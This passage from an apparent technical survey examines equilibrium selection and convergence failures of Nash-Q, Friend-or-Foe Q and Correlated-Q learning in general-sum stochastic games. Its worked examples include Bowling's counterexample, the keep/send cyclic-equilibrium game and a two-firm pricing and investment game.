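The first inequality holds because player 2's departure from $(x,y)$ can't lower player 1's payoff, and the last because $x'$ is a best response to $y'$ in the second version. Swapping the two versions gives the same bound in the other direction, so the values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the backup is a contraction. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the argument shows that all the saddle points of one game give the same payoffs. The conditions therefore work by restricting learning to games in which the players'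 choice among global optima, or among saddle points, doesn't affect their payoffs. The players still have to agree on whether to select a global optimum or a saddle point, since the stag hunt has one of each, worth 4 and 3 respectively.

### Bowling's counterexample

The 1998 proof allowed some stage games to have a global optimum and others a saddle point. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling, 2000) showed that this left a gap in the proof, using a game with three states. The first state offers no choices and leads to the second, where the players play the game below once and then move to a final state with value zero. Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

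| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1 | 1 − 2ε, 1 + ε |
| D | 1 + ε, 1 − 2ε | 1 − ε, 1 − ε |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. D pays each player $\varepsilon$ more than C whatever the other does, so both play D and get $1-\varepsilon$, although both would be better off playing C. The equilibrium is a saddle point, because each player gains if the other switches to C. Now suppose the learners' estimates are slightly wrong:

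| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 + ε, 1 + ε | 1 − ε, 1 |
| D | 1, 1 − ε | 1 − 2ε, 1 − 2ε |

Every entry is off by exactly $\varepsilon$. But C is now better whatever the other player does, so both play C and get $1+\varepsilon$, a global optimum. The equilibrium value is off by $2\varepsilon$, and the backup to the first state leaves an error of $2\gamma\varepsilon$. A contraction would leave at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. If $\gamma$ is above 1/2, the error is larger after the update than before.

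Both tables have a single equilibrium, so selection played no role. The value jumped because each player was nearly indifferent between its own actions, but its choice affected its partner's payoff. With slightly different payoffs, the jump can be arbitrarily large relative to the error. Let each player get 1 if the other plays C, and lose $\varepsilon$ if it plays C itself. In equilibrium, both play D and get 0. If the learners get the sign of $\varepsilon$ wrong, an error of $2\varepsilon$ in the affected entries, the equilibrium of the learned table has both playing C and getting $1+\varepsilon$.

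The counterexample refutes a step in the proof, but Nash-Q would still learn this game. The payoffs in the middle state are immediate rewards, so the learners' estimates of them become accurate, and then so do their estimates of the first state's value. In a game with loops, though, a state's value can depend on itself, and the estimates don't settle if the error grows at each backup.

Bowling repaired the proof by requiring that either every stage game encountered during learning, and the one at the true Q-values, has a global optimum, or every one has a saddle point. Hu and Wellman's 2003 journal version adopted a similar restriction and also requires learners to use the permitted type of equilibrium in their updates.

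This makes the theorem correct but hard to use. Bowling observed that a stage game can satisfy the condition at one update and violate it at the next, and that all the estimates must satisfy the same property as the true Q-values, which nobody knows in advance. Well-behaved rewards don't guarantee that the condition holds. *Decentralized Learning for Stochastic Games* (2023) explains that continuation values can turn a stage game into an arbitrary general-sum game. Shoham and colleagues found it hard to think of natural games that satisfy the condition beyond zero-sum games, which always have a saddle point, and games where all players share the same payoffs, which always have a global optimum.

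### Friend-or-Foe Q

In 2001, Michael Littman introduced a separate algorithm for each of the two conditions. Friend-Q sets a player's value to the largest entry in its own table, as if the other players would always help it reach that outcome. Foe-Q sets the value to the most a player can guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Both calculations use only the learner's own table, and neither involves selecting an equilibrium.

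Friend-Q and Foe-Q always converge, because neither calculation can enlarge an error. The limit is an equilibrium if the game fits the algorithm's assumption, but may not be one otherwise. In the Go/Stay game, where staying gives 0.5, a Friend-Q learner values step 2 at 3, whichever player it is. Two Friend-Q learners both go, player 1 plays A, player 2 plays B, and both get 0. This is the mismatch from the last section, and here learning converges to it. A Foe-Q learner values step 2 at only 0.75 and stays, because going alone gives 0. Two Foe-Q learners get 0.5 each. Both staying is an equilibrium, but both players would get more if they went and then played (A,A), (B,B) or even the mixed equilibrium.

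### Two grid games

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested Nash-Q on two small games that violate the conditions of its convergence theorem. In both, two agents start in the bottom corners of a three-by-three grid and simultaneously move one cell at a time. If they try to enter the same non-goal cell, they bounce back and lose 1 each. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, and the game ends when either agent gets there, so an agent that falls behind gets nothing. The discount factor is 0.99.

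In the first grid, each agent's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite its start. The shortest route takes four moves and is worth $0.99^3 \times 100$, about 97. Both agents can take such a route without colliding, for example if one crosses the bottom row while the other goes up first. The game has several such equilibria, but they all give the same Q-values, and learning converged consistently.

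In the second grid the agents share one goal, the middle cell of the top row, three moves away. The quick way out of a corner is through the middle of the bottom row, but only one agent can take it. An agent that goes straight up from its corner succeeds only half the time. If one agent takes the middle and the other goes up, the first is sure to arrive in three moves, which is worth 98. The other arrives with it half the time, which is worth 49. Writing $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the agents' values at the start, the stage game there is approximately:

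| | Agent 2: Middle | Agent 2: Up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: Middle | −1 + 0.99v₁, −1 + 0.99v₂ | 98, 49 |
| Agent 1: Up | 49, 98 | 49 + 0.25v₁, 49 + 0.25v₂ |

If both try for the middle, they collide and start again. If both go up, each has an even chance of getting past the barrier, and one time in four neither does and they start again.

The game has three equilibrium Q-functions. In the first, agent 1 gets the middle and the agents' values are (98, 49). In the second, agent 2 gets it and the values are (49, 98). In the third, each agent tries for the middle about 97% of the time and has a value of about 49.4. Learning sometimes failed to converge in this game.

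The table suggests how that could happen. If the learners begin with $v_1 = v_2 = 0$ and already know the later values, the stage game resembles chicken, and the two pure equilibria tie at a total of 147. Once the values reach (98, 49), agent 1 prefers the middle whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 goes up, and this is the only equilibrium of the stage game. An early selection can therefore lock itself in. But if the selection alternates for a while, the estimates end up somewhere between the two, say at 73.5 for each agent. The learners then estimate that a collision is worth −1 + 0.99 × 73.5, about 72, which is more than the 49 from giving way. Each agent prefers the middle whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium of the estimated game is a collision. Averaging the values of the two good equilibria has removed both from the estimated game, and neither reappears until the estimates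 fall.

A mismatch between learners would do more lasting damage. If each learner selects the equilibrium with the highest payoff for itself, agent 1's tables settle on (98, 49) and agent 2's on (49, 98), and both then head for the middle at every step. In agent 1's table, colliding is still worth about 96, because the update adds the discounted value of agent 1's chosen equilibrium to the penalty of −1. Thousands of collisions wouldn't change that estimate, even though the actual payoff of colliding forever is −100.

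Even the first grid has this problem. Its equilibria share one set of Q-values, so the learners can converge to the same Q-values and still choose incompatible routes. If each plans to cross along the bottom row while the other goes up, they collide on the first move.

Hu and Wellman also compared Nash-Q learners with ordinary Q-learners. Pairs of Nash-Q learners were more likely to find a jointly optimal path in both grids, and both agents did better when at least one of them used Nash-Q. The experiments support Nash-Q as a practical improvement and show that it can converge even when the theorem's conditions don't hold. But two nine-cell grids can't show how often it would converge in larger games.

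### Correlated-Q learning

In 2003, Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall replaced the Nash equilibrium in the update with a correlated equilibrium. Their algorithm, Correlated-Q learning, is otherwise the same. Linear programming can maximise any linear objective over all the correlated equilibria of a stage game, so the selection rule becomes an explicit part of the method. They tried four rules, and the two games below, the A/B game from step 2 and chicken, show how the rules differ.

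| Rule | What it maximises | A/B game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | Any mix of (A,A) and (B,B) | 5.25 each |
| Egalitarian | The lowest payoff | A fair coin, 2 each | 5.25 each |
| Republican | The highest payoff | 3, 1 or 1, 3 | 7, 2 or 2, 7 |
| Libertarian | Each player's own payoff | A against B, 0 each | Both go straight, 0 each |

The utilitarian, egalitarian and republican rules each give all the players a common objective. If that objective has a unique maximum, as it does under the egalitarian rule in both games, players who compute it separately choose the same equilibrium. If it has several, as it does under the republican rule in both games, they also need a tie-break. Under the libertarian rule, each player picks its favourite equilibrium and plays its own part of it, so the players' actions are mismatched whenever their favourites are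 incompatible.

Correlation could in principle remove the jump in the A/B game with a bonus. If the players used a weighted coin that selects (A,A) with probability $(1+b)/2$, that probability would rise smoothly from 0 at $b$ = −1 to 1 at $b$ = 1, and player 1's value would rise smoothly from 1 to 4. None of the four rules does this. The utilitarian and republican rules switch abruptly from (B,B) to (A,A) when $b$ crosses 0, and the egalitarian rule keeps the coin fair until one of the two outcomes stops being an equilibrium. A smooth rule wouldn't help in Bowling's prisoner's dilemma, because a game in which each player has one action that is always better has only one correlated equilibrium.

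Greenwald and Hall reported that all four versions converged to equilibrium policies in their test games, but they had no proof of convergence. Shoham and colleagues noted that the learners ended up at Nash equilibria that used no correlation. Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues (2005), in *Multiagent Learning in Games*, later studied value iteration, the version of the method that is given the rewards and transitions and updates every state in each sweep. With the egalitarian rule, it cycled repeatedly through the same policies in Hu and Wellman's first grid. Nash-Q converged every time in that grid, so the unique Q-values there did not guarantee convergence under every selection rule. The group also found cycles in randomly generated games with up to ten states, and proved that in some two-state games where the players take turns, value iteration cycles under any natural selection rule.

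The policies in a cycle form an equilibrium if the players follow them in rotation and all know which policy comes next. But an algorithm that stops at an arbitrary sweep and returns only the latest policy leaves out the other policies that this equilibrium requires.

### Selecting after learning

Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that players cannot feasibly avoid these problems by learning the game first and selecting an equilibrium afterwards. The equilibrium selected at a state determines that state's value, which affects the equilibria of every state that leads to it, so there is no single set of Q-values to learn before selecting. The number of equilibria can also grow exponentially with the number of states. The twice-played battle of the sexes has nine, and playing it twenty times, with policies that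 depend only on the round, gives $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion.

If any equilibrium is acceptable, having many of them is not a difficulty in itself. Backward induction with a fixed selection rule solves each stage game once without listing the alternatives, so twenty rounds require twenty selections. The players could also learn only the rewards and transitions, which don't depend on the selection, and solve the game later with an agreed rule.

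Selecting the best equilibrium at each step need not produce the best equilibrium of the whole game. Suppose step 2 of the Go/Stay game has a third option C, where (C,C) gives each player 1.9 and C gives nothing with A or B, and staying gives each player 1.5. The welfare-maximising rule at step 2 selects (A,A) or (B,B), because either gives a total of 4, compared with 3.8 for (C,C). One player then expects only 1 and stays, so the game ends with a total of 3. If the players had selected (C,C), both would have had a reason to go. To find this out, they have to compare combinations of selections across steps, and there can be exponentially many combinations.

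Bowling and Veloso propose that learners observe each other and adapt, so that the choice of equilibrium emerges from play. They examine fictitious play and a related method in which each agent keeps a model of its opponents. Neither method solves the stage game outright. Both can play only deterministic policies, which limits them to pure equilibria, and learners with conflicting interests may still have reasons not to adapt.

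### Why use stage equilibria at all?

Shoham and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They ask why a stage-game equilibrium would be relevant to players in an extended game, even if the players could "by magic" pick out one for every stage game. A one-step equilibrium accounts for a single choice, while a strategy for a stochastic game can respond to all previous play.

The one-step deviation argument partly answers this. If the Q-values come from the policies that the players will follow, then stage equilibria at every state together form a Markov perfect equilibrium. The stage equilibrium is therefore relevant once learning has converged, if it does converge. The argument does not apply during learning, because the Q-values then mix the values of equilibria that the learners selected at different times, and may not be the values of any policy.

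The argument also covers only policies that ignore the past. Two patient players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma forever can cooperate in equilibrium if each threatens to stop once the other defects. But in a game with a single state, a Nash-Q learner adds the same continuation value to every outcome, so defection remains the better action and the learner never finds the cooperative equilibrium. The objection therefore holds here, and answering it requires including some record of past play in the state.

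Shoham and colleagues also criticize how a learner is supposed to act on its Q-values. A minimax strategy guarantees its player a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, but a Nash strategy does not. If there are several optimal equilibria, the players need an "oracle" to coordinate on one, and if they have an oracle, it's unclear why they should use learning to coordinate. Correlated-Q learning explicitly relies on a signal, but Shoham and colleagues see no reason why the signal in a computed equilibrium should be available to the players when they act.

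One reply is that whoever programs all the learners can act as the oracle by giving them the same selection rule and random seed. Shoham and colleagues discuss agents whose central designer cannot or will not work out an optimal policy for them and instead gives each one a learning procedure that converges to it. They argue that equilibrium analysis has no role there, because the agents are not free to deviate from the procedure. That seems right for a team of robots with one owner. Equilibrium, however, was meant for agents with different owners, who can agree on a convention but can't be forced to keep it. An equilibrium is useful there because nobody gains by breaking the convention, but the convention has to come from somewhere other than the learning algorithm.

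### What later work guarantees

In 2006, Shoham, Powers and Grenager's *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* listed extending Q-learning to general-sum stochastic games among the field's "frustrating dead ends", in contrast to its success in zero-sum and common-payoff games.

That contrast persists in recent work. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, still work with the two classes in which a saddle point or a global optimum always exists, and say that multi-agent reinforcement learning relies on heuristics and often lacks strong theoretical guarantees. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes that reinforcement learning generally has no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings, where the learner stores a separate number for every state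 and action. Nash-Q has difficulties even in tabular settings, which include every example in this section.

Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023), in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, also aim for a Nash equilibrium but use a different method from Nash-Q. Their learner does not observe its opponent's strategy or actions, so it does not have to solve for a Nash equilibrium at every step. They prove that it converges to a Nash equilibrium of the full-information game in any two-player game with finitely many states and actions. Theorems like this do not determine which equilibrium the players reach, and the learning rules that try to control this start from different principles than Nash-Q.

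## A two-state game that defeats every step-by-step selection rule

No better selection rule would let Nash-Q or Correlated-Q learners settle on a stationary equilibrium in every game. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showed this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005) with a two-state game in which only one player moves in each state.

### The keep/send game

In state 1, player 1 either keeps the game there or sends it to state 2. In state 2, player 2 either keeps it there or sends it back. The discount factor is 3/4, and the rewards are:

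| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

The mover always earns 1 by keeping and nothing by sending. Player 1 earns 3 when player 2 keeps, and player 2 earns 3 when player 1 sends.

No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium, because one player can always gain by changing its action. For each pair, the table shows that player's expected return from the state where it moves, first if it follows its policy and then if it changes its action once.

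| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who wants to change | Payoff now | Payoff after one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | Player 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Send | Keep | Player 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Send | Send | Player 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep | Send | Player 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each change leads to the next row, and the last leads back to the first.

In any stationary equilibrium, therefore, at least one player randomises. In fact both must, because if either uses a deterministic policy, the other strictly prefers one of its actions. A player that randomises is indifferent between its actions, and this pins down the whole solution. Keeping forever is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 to player 1, so its value in state 1 is 4. Sending must be worth the same, so three-quarters of its value in state 2 is 4, and that value is 16/3. If player 2 sends with probability $q$, player 1's value in state 2 is

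$$(1-q)\left(3 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}{3}\right) + q\left(\tfrac34\cdot 4\right) = 7 - 4q,$$

which equals 16/3 when $q$ = 5/12. By the same reasoning, player 2's values are 4 in state 2 and 16/3 in state 1. If player 1 sends with probability $p$, player 2's value in state 1 is $4 + 2p$, so $p$ = 2/3.

Player 1's payoffs thus determine how often player 2 sends, and player 2's payoffs determine how often player 1 sends. The need to randomise is surprising because each mover knows the state and everything that has happened, whereas players in matching pennies randomise to hide a simultaneous choice.

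### Information missing from the Q-values

These are the Q-values at the equilibrium:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, send | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, keep | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, send | 3 | 4 |

In the stage game at state 1, only player 1 chooses, and both of its actions are worth 4 to it. Every mix of the two is therefore an equilibrium, and player 2 gets between 4 and 6 depending on the mix. Player 2 is indifferent in state 2 only if it gets 16/3 in state 1, which requires player 1 to send with probability 2/3. The stage game at state 1 gives no reason to select that mix over any other.

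Using the whole table of Q-values doesn't help either, because games with different equilibria can have the same table. Suppose player 1 gets 1/4 instead of 0 when it sends, and 3 1/4 instead of 3 when player 2 keeps. Player 1 is now indifferent in state 1 if its value in state 2 is 5, because 1/4 + 3/4 × 5 = 4. Player 2 must therefore send with probability 1/2, since 7 − 4 × 1/2 = 5. Player 1's Q-value when player 2 keeps is still 3 1/4 + 3/4 × 5 = 7, and no other entry changes. A method that uses only the Q-values would have to return 5/12 in one game and 1/2 in the other from identical inputs.

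Zinkevich and colleagues define a class of games they call NoSDE (pronounced "nasty"). These are two-player, two-state games with deterministic transitions, one mover per state, at most two actions, and no deterministic stationary equilibrium. Each has a unique stationary equilibrium. They prove that for every NoSDE game there is another with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium policy and different state values (Theorem 1).

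The state values contain the missing information. If a learner also knows that player 1's value in state 2 is 16/3, it can solve 7 − 4q = 16/3 for q. Zinkevich and colleagues mention in a footnote that storing both kinds of value might avoid the problem, but don't pursue it. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, show that the idea works for every two-player game in which the players take turns. Given the state values of some stationary equilibrium, linear programming quickly finds policies that produce them, so the hard part is finding the state values.

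### Why value iteration never settles

For value iteration, where the rewards and transitions are known, Zinkevich and colleagues define a selection rule as any function that maps the Q-values to a policy that is a correlated equilibrium of the stage game at each state. The function may use the Q-values of all states at once. This definition covers every rule that picks a Nash equilibrium, as well as the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. It excludes rules that also use state values, the update number or past selections.

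The definition doesn't cover Friend-Q and Foe-Q, but they don't solve the game either. Two Friend-Q learners would both send and two Foe-Q learners would both keep, and the table of deterministic policies shows that in either case one player would gain by changing its policy.

Theorem 4 states that in the keep/send game, starting from values of zero, no selection rule makes value iteration converge to the equilibrium values. Tracing the updates shows why. Let a player's gap be its value in the state where the other player moves, minus its value in the state where it moves itself. Sending gains three-quarters of the gap and gives up a reward of 1, so a player sends if its gap is above 4/3 and keeps if it is below. The gaps start at zero and develop as follows:

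| Update | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's new gap | Player 2's new gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | Send | Keep | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Send | Send | −2.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Keep | Send | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | Keep | Keep | 1.25 | −1 |
| 6 | Keep | Keep | 2.94 | −1.75 |
| 7 | Send | Keep | 3 | 2 |

Update 7 leaves the same gaps as update 2, so the same five policies repeat forever. A stage game of this kind has more than one equilibrium only when the mover's gap is exactly 4/3, which never happens. Each stage game therefore has one equilibrium at every update, so the theorem can cover every selection rule. This differs from the A/B game, where value iteration could jump because two equilibria of the same stage game were nearly tied.

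A specially designed rule could stay at the equilibrium if it started there, by breaking ties with probabilities of exactly 2/3 and 5/12. But its designer would need to know those probabilities in advance, and the rule would be wrong for the partner game. The utilitarian rule can't stay at the equilibrium. At the equilibrium Q-values, it selects send in state 1, for a total of 10 instead of 8, and keep in state 2, for a total of 11 instead of 7. The new gaps are 3 and 2, the same as after update 2, so the values enter the cycle after a single update. More generally, Theorem 3 shows that value iteration under the utilitarian rule doesn't converge to the equilibrium values of any NoSDE game, whatever values it starts from.

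### Playing the cycle

Zinkevich and colleagues propose the cycle itself as the solution. A cyclic policy is a finite list of stationary policies that the players follow in rotation. It is a cyclic equilibrium if, at every position in the list, no player gains by deviating in the stage game whose continuation values come from the next position. Their general definition uses correlated equilibria, with a referee who has a clock and tells each player its action, but in a turn-taking game a clock is enough.

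Value iteration computes each policy as a response to the values from the update before it, so the players have to follow the policies in reverse order. For the keep/send game the schedule is:

| Clock | Player 1, if in state 1 | Player 2, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send | Send |
| 2 | Send | Keep |
| 3 | Keep | Keep |
| 4 | Keep | Keep |
| 5 | Keep | Send |

Suppose play starts in state 1 with the clock at 1. Player 1 sends, player 2 keeps for three steps and then sends the game back, and the cycle repeats. Every five steps, player 1 collects 9 and player 2 collects 6, an average of 1.8 and 1.2 per step. In the stationary equilibrium, their long-run averages are about 1.21 and 1.13.

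Player 2 returns the game at clock 5 because player 1 will then send immediately, which gives player 2 a reward of 3. Returning it earlier doesn't bring that reward forward, because player 1 would keep the game until the clock reached 1. The players' actions depend only on the state and the clock, unlike in strategies such as tit-for-tat, where players respond to each other's past behaviour.

The algorithm that extracts a cycle, GetCycle, has three steps:

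1. Run value iteration for $T$ updates and save every policy and value function.
2. Among the recent value functions, find the one closest to the final one, preferring the most recent if there is a tie.
3. If it lies $k$ updates back, return the last $k$ policies in reverse order.

If the two value functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$ by deviating from the cycle. In the keep/send game, with $k = 5$, this bound is about $0.98\varepsilon$. The values are bounded, so two value functions must eventually come within $\varepsilon$ of each other, but Zinkevich and colleagues leave open how many updates this takes and how long the cycle will be. For NoSDE games, their Theorem 2 guarantees that GetCycle with the utilitarian rule finds an exact cyclic equilibrium after finitely many updates from any starting values.

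The cycles can be very long. Slides by Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006) describe a game with one state for each player. In A's state, player A can quit, which gives A 1 and B −2, or send the game to B's state. In B's state, player B can quit, which gives A 2 and B −1, or send the game back. The cycle has four policies with a discount factor of 2/3 and eight with 0.9. With 0.999999 it has about 693,000, roughly the number of steps it takes for a discounted payoff of 2 to shrink to 1.

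### How often random games cycle

Zinkevich and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They generated two-player games with random deterministic transitions and rewards drawn uniformly from the integers 0 to 99, then ran value iteration for 1,000 updates with a discount factor of 0.75. If the last two value functions differed by at most 0.0001, they counted the game as having converged to a stationary policy. If instead each value function in a full cycle matched the one k updates earlier, for some k up to 100, they counted the game as having converged to a cycle.

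The turn-taking games had two to five states and two to ten actions, with 1,000 games per setting. Value iteration reached a stationary equilibrium in most of them. Of the games where it did not, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that value iteration did not find. If cycles of length 100 or less count as convergence, value iteration converged in 99.99% of the games.

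In a second set of 100 games per setting, both players had two or three actions in every state. The methods converged to a stationary equilibrium less often as the number of states grew, because a larger game has more places where a cycle can start. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions, none of the eight methods tested (Friend and Foe value iteration, a utilitarian Nash rule and five correlated-equilibrium rules) converged to a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian correlated rule by itself converged to a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

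The experiments show that failure doesn't require a specially constructed game. They are weaker evidence of how often it would occur in practice, since real problems rarely have random rewards and transitions. The short cycles may also depend on the discount factor of 0.75, given how quickly the cycle grows in the quitting game. Zinkevich and colleagues cite a less artificial case, a 1999 study by Tesauro and Kephart of software agents that set prices.

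### Stationary and time-dependent equilibria

Value iteration can fail to find a stationary equilibrium even though one always exists. Farina's notes prove existence with a map that shifts each player's policy towards actions whose Q-values exceed the value of the state. The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination of policies unchanged, and that combination is an equilibrium. But the theorem gives no efficient way to find it, and applying the map repeatedly may not converge to it.

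Later work suggests that no efficient method exists even for finding a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is weaker than a correlated equilibrium because each player decides whether to obey the signal before learning its own recommendation. In a one-step game, linear programming finds one easily. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding a stationary one in a stochastic game is PPAD-hard in general, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem. The result holds even for approximate equilibria in two-player turn-taking games with a discount factor of 1/2. The weaker goal doesn't help in turn-taking games because only one player moves in each state, so there is nothing to correlate and every coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

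The proof translates a circuit into a game. Each wire's value becomes the probability that some player chooses a particular action in its state, and small groups of states enforce the gates. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) proves a similar result for games with many players, and its gate for copying a value shows how this works. If the output player's probability is lower than the input player's, a third player does better by moving the game to the input player's state, where the output player loses reward. The output player avoids this by raising its probability, so the two probabilities can't differ in equilibrium. Similarly, player 1's payoffs in the keep/send game force player 2's probability to be 5/12, and changing two rewards moves it to 1/2.

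Jin and colleagues also show that a stationary equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time if the players take turns and each receives rewards of a consistent sign only in a single state that it controls. The keep/send game does not meet this condition, since each player gets its reward of 3 in the state that the other controls.

The problem becomes much easier if policies may depend on time. With a discount factor of 3/4, payoffs after the first 17 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight, so the players can treat the game as ending there, solve it by backward induction and lose very little. In a turn-taking game each step requires only the mover's best action, and in other games linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium at each step. (Time-dependent Nash equilibria remain hard when players move simultaneously, because a single step can be any one-step game.)

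Value iteration starting from zero is the same computation as backward induction. Backward induction keeps the policies from all the updates and uses them in reverse order, while an algorithm meant to find a stationary policy keeps only the last one. The keep/send computation therefore produces a correct equilibrium for finite games of every length, although it never approaches the stationary equilibrium.

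If the players don't know the rewards and transitions, they also have to explore. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a time-dependent coarse correlated equilibrium in a polynomial number of trial episodes. Earlier methods for learning such policies needed a number of episodes exponential in the number of players. At each state and step, the learned policy replays a joint action drawn at random from a record of what the players did there in training. Without a central coordinator, the players need a shared source of randomness to draw the same entry.

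Results from the last two years have made the boundary sharper:

- Hansen and Nie (2025) proved that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-player turn-taking game is PPAD-complete. With three players, every stationary equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities. With four, finding one is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given integer, a problem with no known efficient solution.
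- Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, studied games in which one player controls all the transitions but both affect the rewards. Coarse correlated equilibria need not be equivalent to Nash equilibria here, yet finding a stationary one is still PPAD-complete. If the players can instead draw a shared random seed at the start and use it to pick complete policies for the whole game, simple learning methods find a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently.
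- *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) aims at the best correlated equilibrium instead of any equilibrium. Stationary policies can then be worse than others, and the best stationary ones are intractable to find. The method keeps a set of achievable values for each state and builds policies that depend on history.

Other researchers change the solution concept to make learning converge. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) models players as risk-averse and prone to random error, and proves convergence to a unique fixed point. That point is an equilibrium for such players, but generally not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) has one player move first in each stage game and gives finite-time error bounds for value iteration. But the order of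 moves does not matter in the keep/send game, because only one player has a choice in each state. Value iteration from zero still cycles, so no error bound that covers this game can shrink to zero.

### Players without a shared clock

A cyclic equilibrium specifies what the players do at each clock position but not where the clock starts. Any of the five positions is a valid start, and the players disagree about which is best. From state 1, player 1 expects 6.82 if the clock starts at 1 and 6.10 if it starts at 2, while player 2 expects 6.21 and 6.28, respectively. If the players compute the cycle separately, the position where GetCycle starts each player's cycle depends on how many updates that player has run. If one runs 1,000 updates and the other runs 1,001, they find the same cycle, but their clocks are one step apart.

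The table shows the average reward per step when the clocks disagree, if play starts in state 1 with player 1's clock at 1:

| Player 2's clock | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as player 1's | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 step ahead | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 steps ahead | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 steps ahead | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 steps ahead (or 1 behind) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Player 2 does worse than its stationary average of 1.13 with any of these errors, and player 1 does worse than its 1.21 with all but the smallest. The players are mismatched even though both computed the same list of policies.

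Players that begin together, agree on the starting position and see every step can keep count without a referee. A player that joins late or loses count can't. Having player 2 reset its clock to 2 whenever player 1 sends would restore the count but destroy the equilibrium, in which player 2 keeps the game because it knows player 1 won't send again until the clock reaches 1. With the reset, player 1 would have no reason to wait, since sending at any time would bring three rounds of player 2 keeping. If player 1 always sends at once, player 2 does better by returning the game immediately, which is worth 4.66 to it, than by keeping it for three steps first, which is worth 4.28.

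## Finding every equilibrium of a pricing and investment game

The keep/send game is hard to solve partly because play keeps returning to the same two states, so nobody can work out one state's value before the other's. In many other games, some changes are permanent. Captured chess pieces don't return to the board, and a firm in a patent race doesn't unlearn what it has discovered. Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015), in *Recursive Lexicographical Search*, call these directional dynamic games and show how to find all of their Markov perfect equilibria. Their main example is a pair of firms that compete on price and can invest in cheaper technology.

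### Two firms and a new technology

The two firms make an identical product at unit costs $c_1$ and $c_2$, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. The firm with the lower cost takes the whole market by charging its rival's cost, so it earns the difference in costs and the other firm earns nothing. Each period, the firms also decide simultaneously whether to buy the best technology available. A firm that buys it lowers its unit cost to $c$ from the next period on. The best technology improves at random, so the state of the game is $(c_1, c_2, c)$.

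A small version shows where multiple equilibria come from. Suppose both firms have a cost of 1, the best technology has just reached a cost of 0 and can't improve further, investing costs 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Working backward:

- If both firms have a cost of 0, neither earns anything again.
- If only one firm has a cost of 0, it earns 1 per period forever. The other won't invest, because it would pay 3 to reach the state where nobody earns anything.
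- If both firms still have a cost of 1, a firm that invests alone gets 1 per period from the next period on, which is worth 9, and pays 3, for a total of 6. If both invest, each loses 3.

From the state where both firms have a cost of 1, there are three equilibria. In the first, firm 1 invests and firm 2 doesn't, with payoffs (6, 0). The second is the reverse, with payoffs (0, 6). In the third, both randomise. Let $P$ be the rival's probability of investing and $V$ the value of the current state. A firm that waits gets nothing now and returns to the same state next period only if the rival has also waited, so $V = 0.9(1-P)V$, which requires $V = 0$. Investing must also be worth 0, so $9(1-P) = 3$ and $P = 2/3$. Each firm therefore invests with probability 2/3 per period until at least one has done so, and both expect to earn nothing.

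If the firms' costs differ, the cost leader earns a profit while it waits, and the equation for $P$ becomes quadratic. Iskhakov and colleagues prove that the game at any one state has one, three or five equilibria, and find all of them exactly by solving two quadratic equations.

### One list of selections for each equilibrium

A game is directional if play that moves from one state to another can never move back, whatever strategies the players use. The pricing game is directional because firms keep the technology they buy and the best technology never gets worse. Backward induction can start from the game's last state, in which all three costs are zero, even though the game has no last period.

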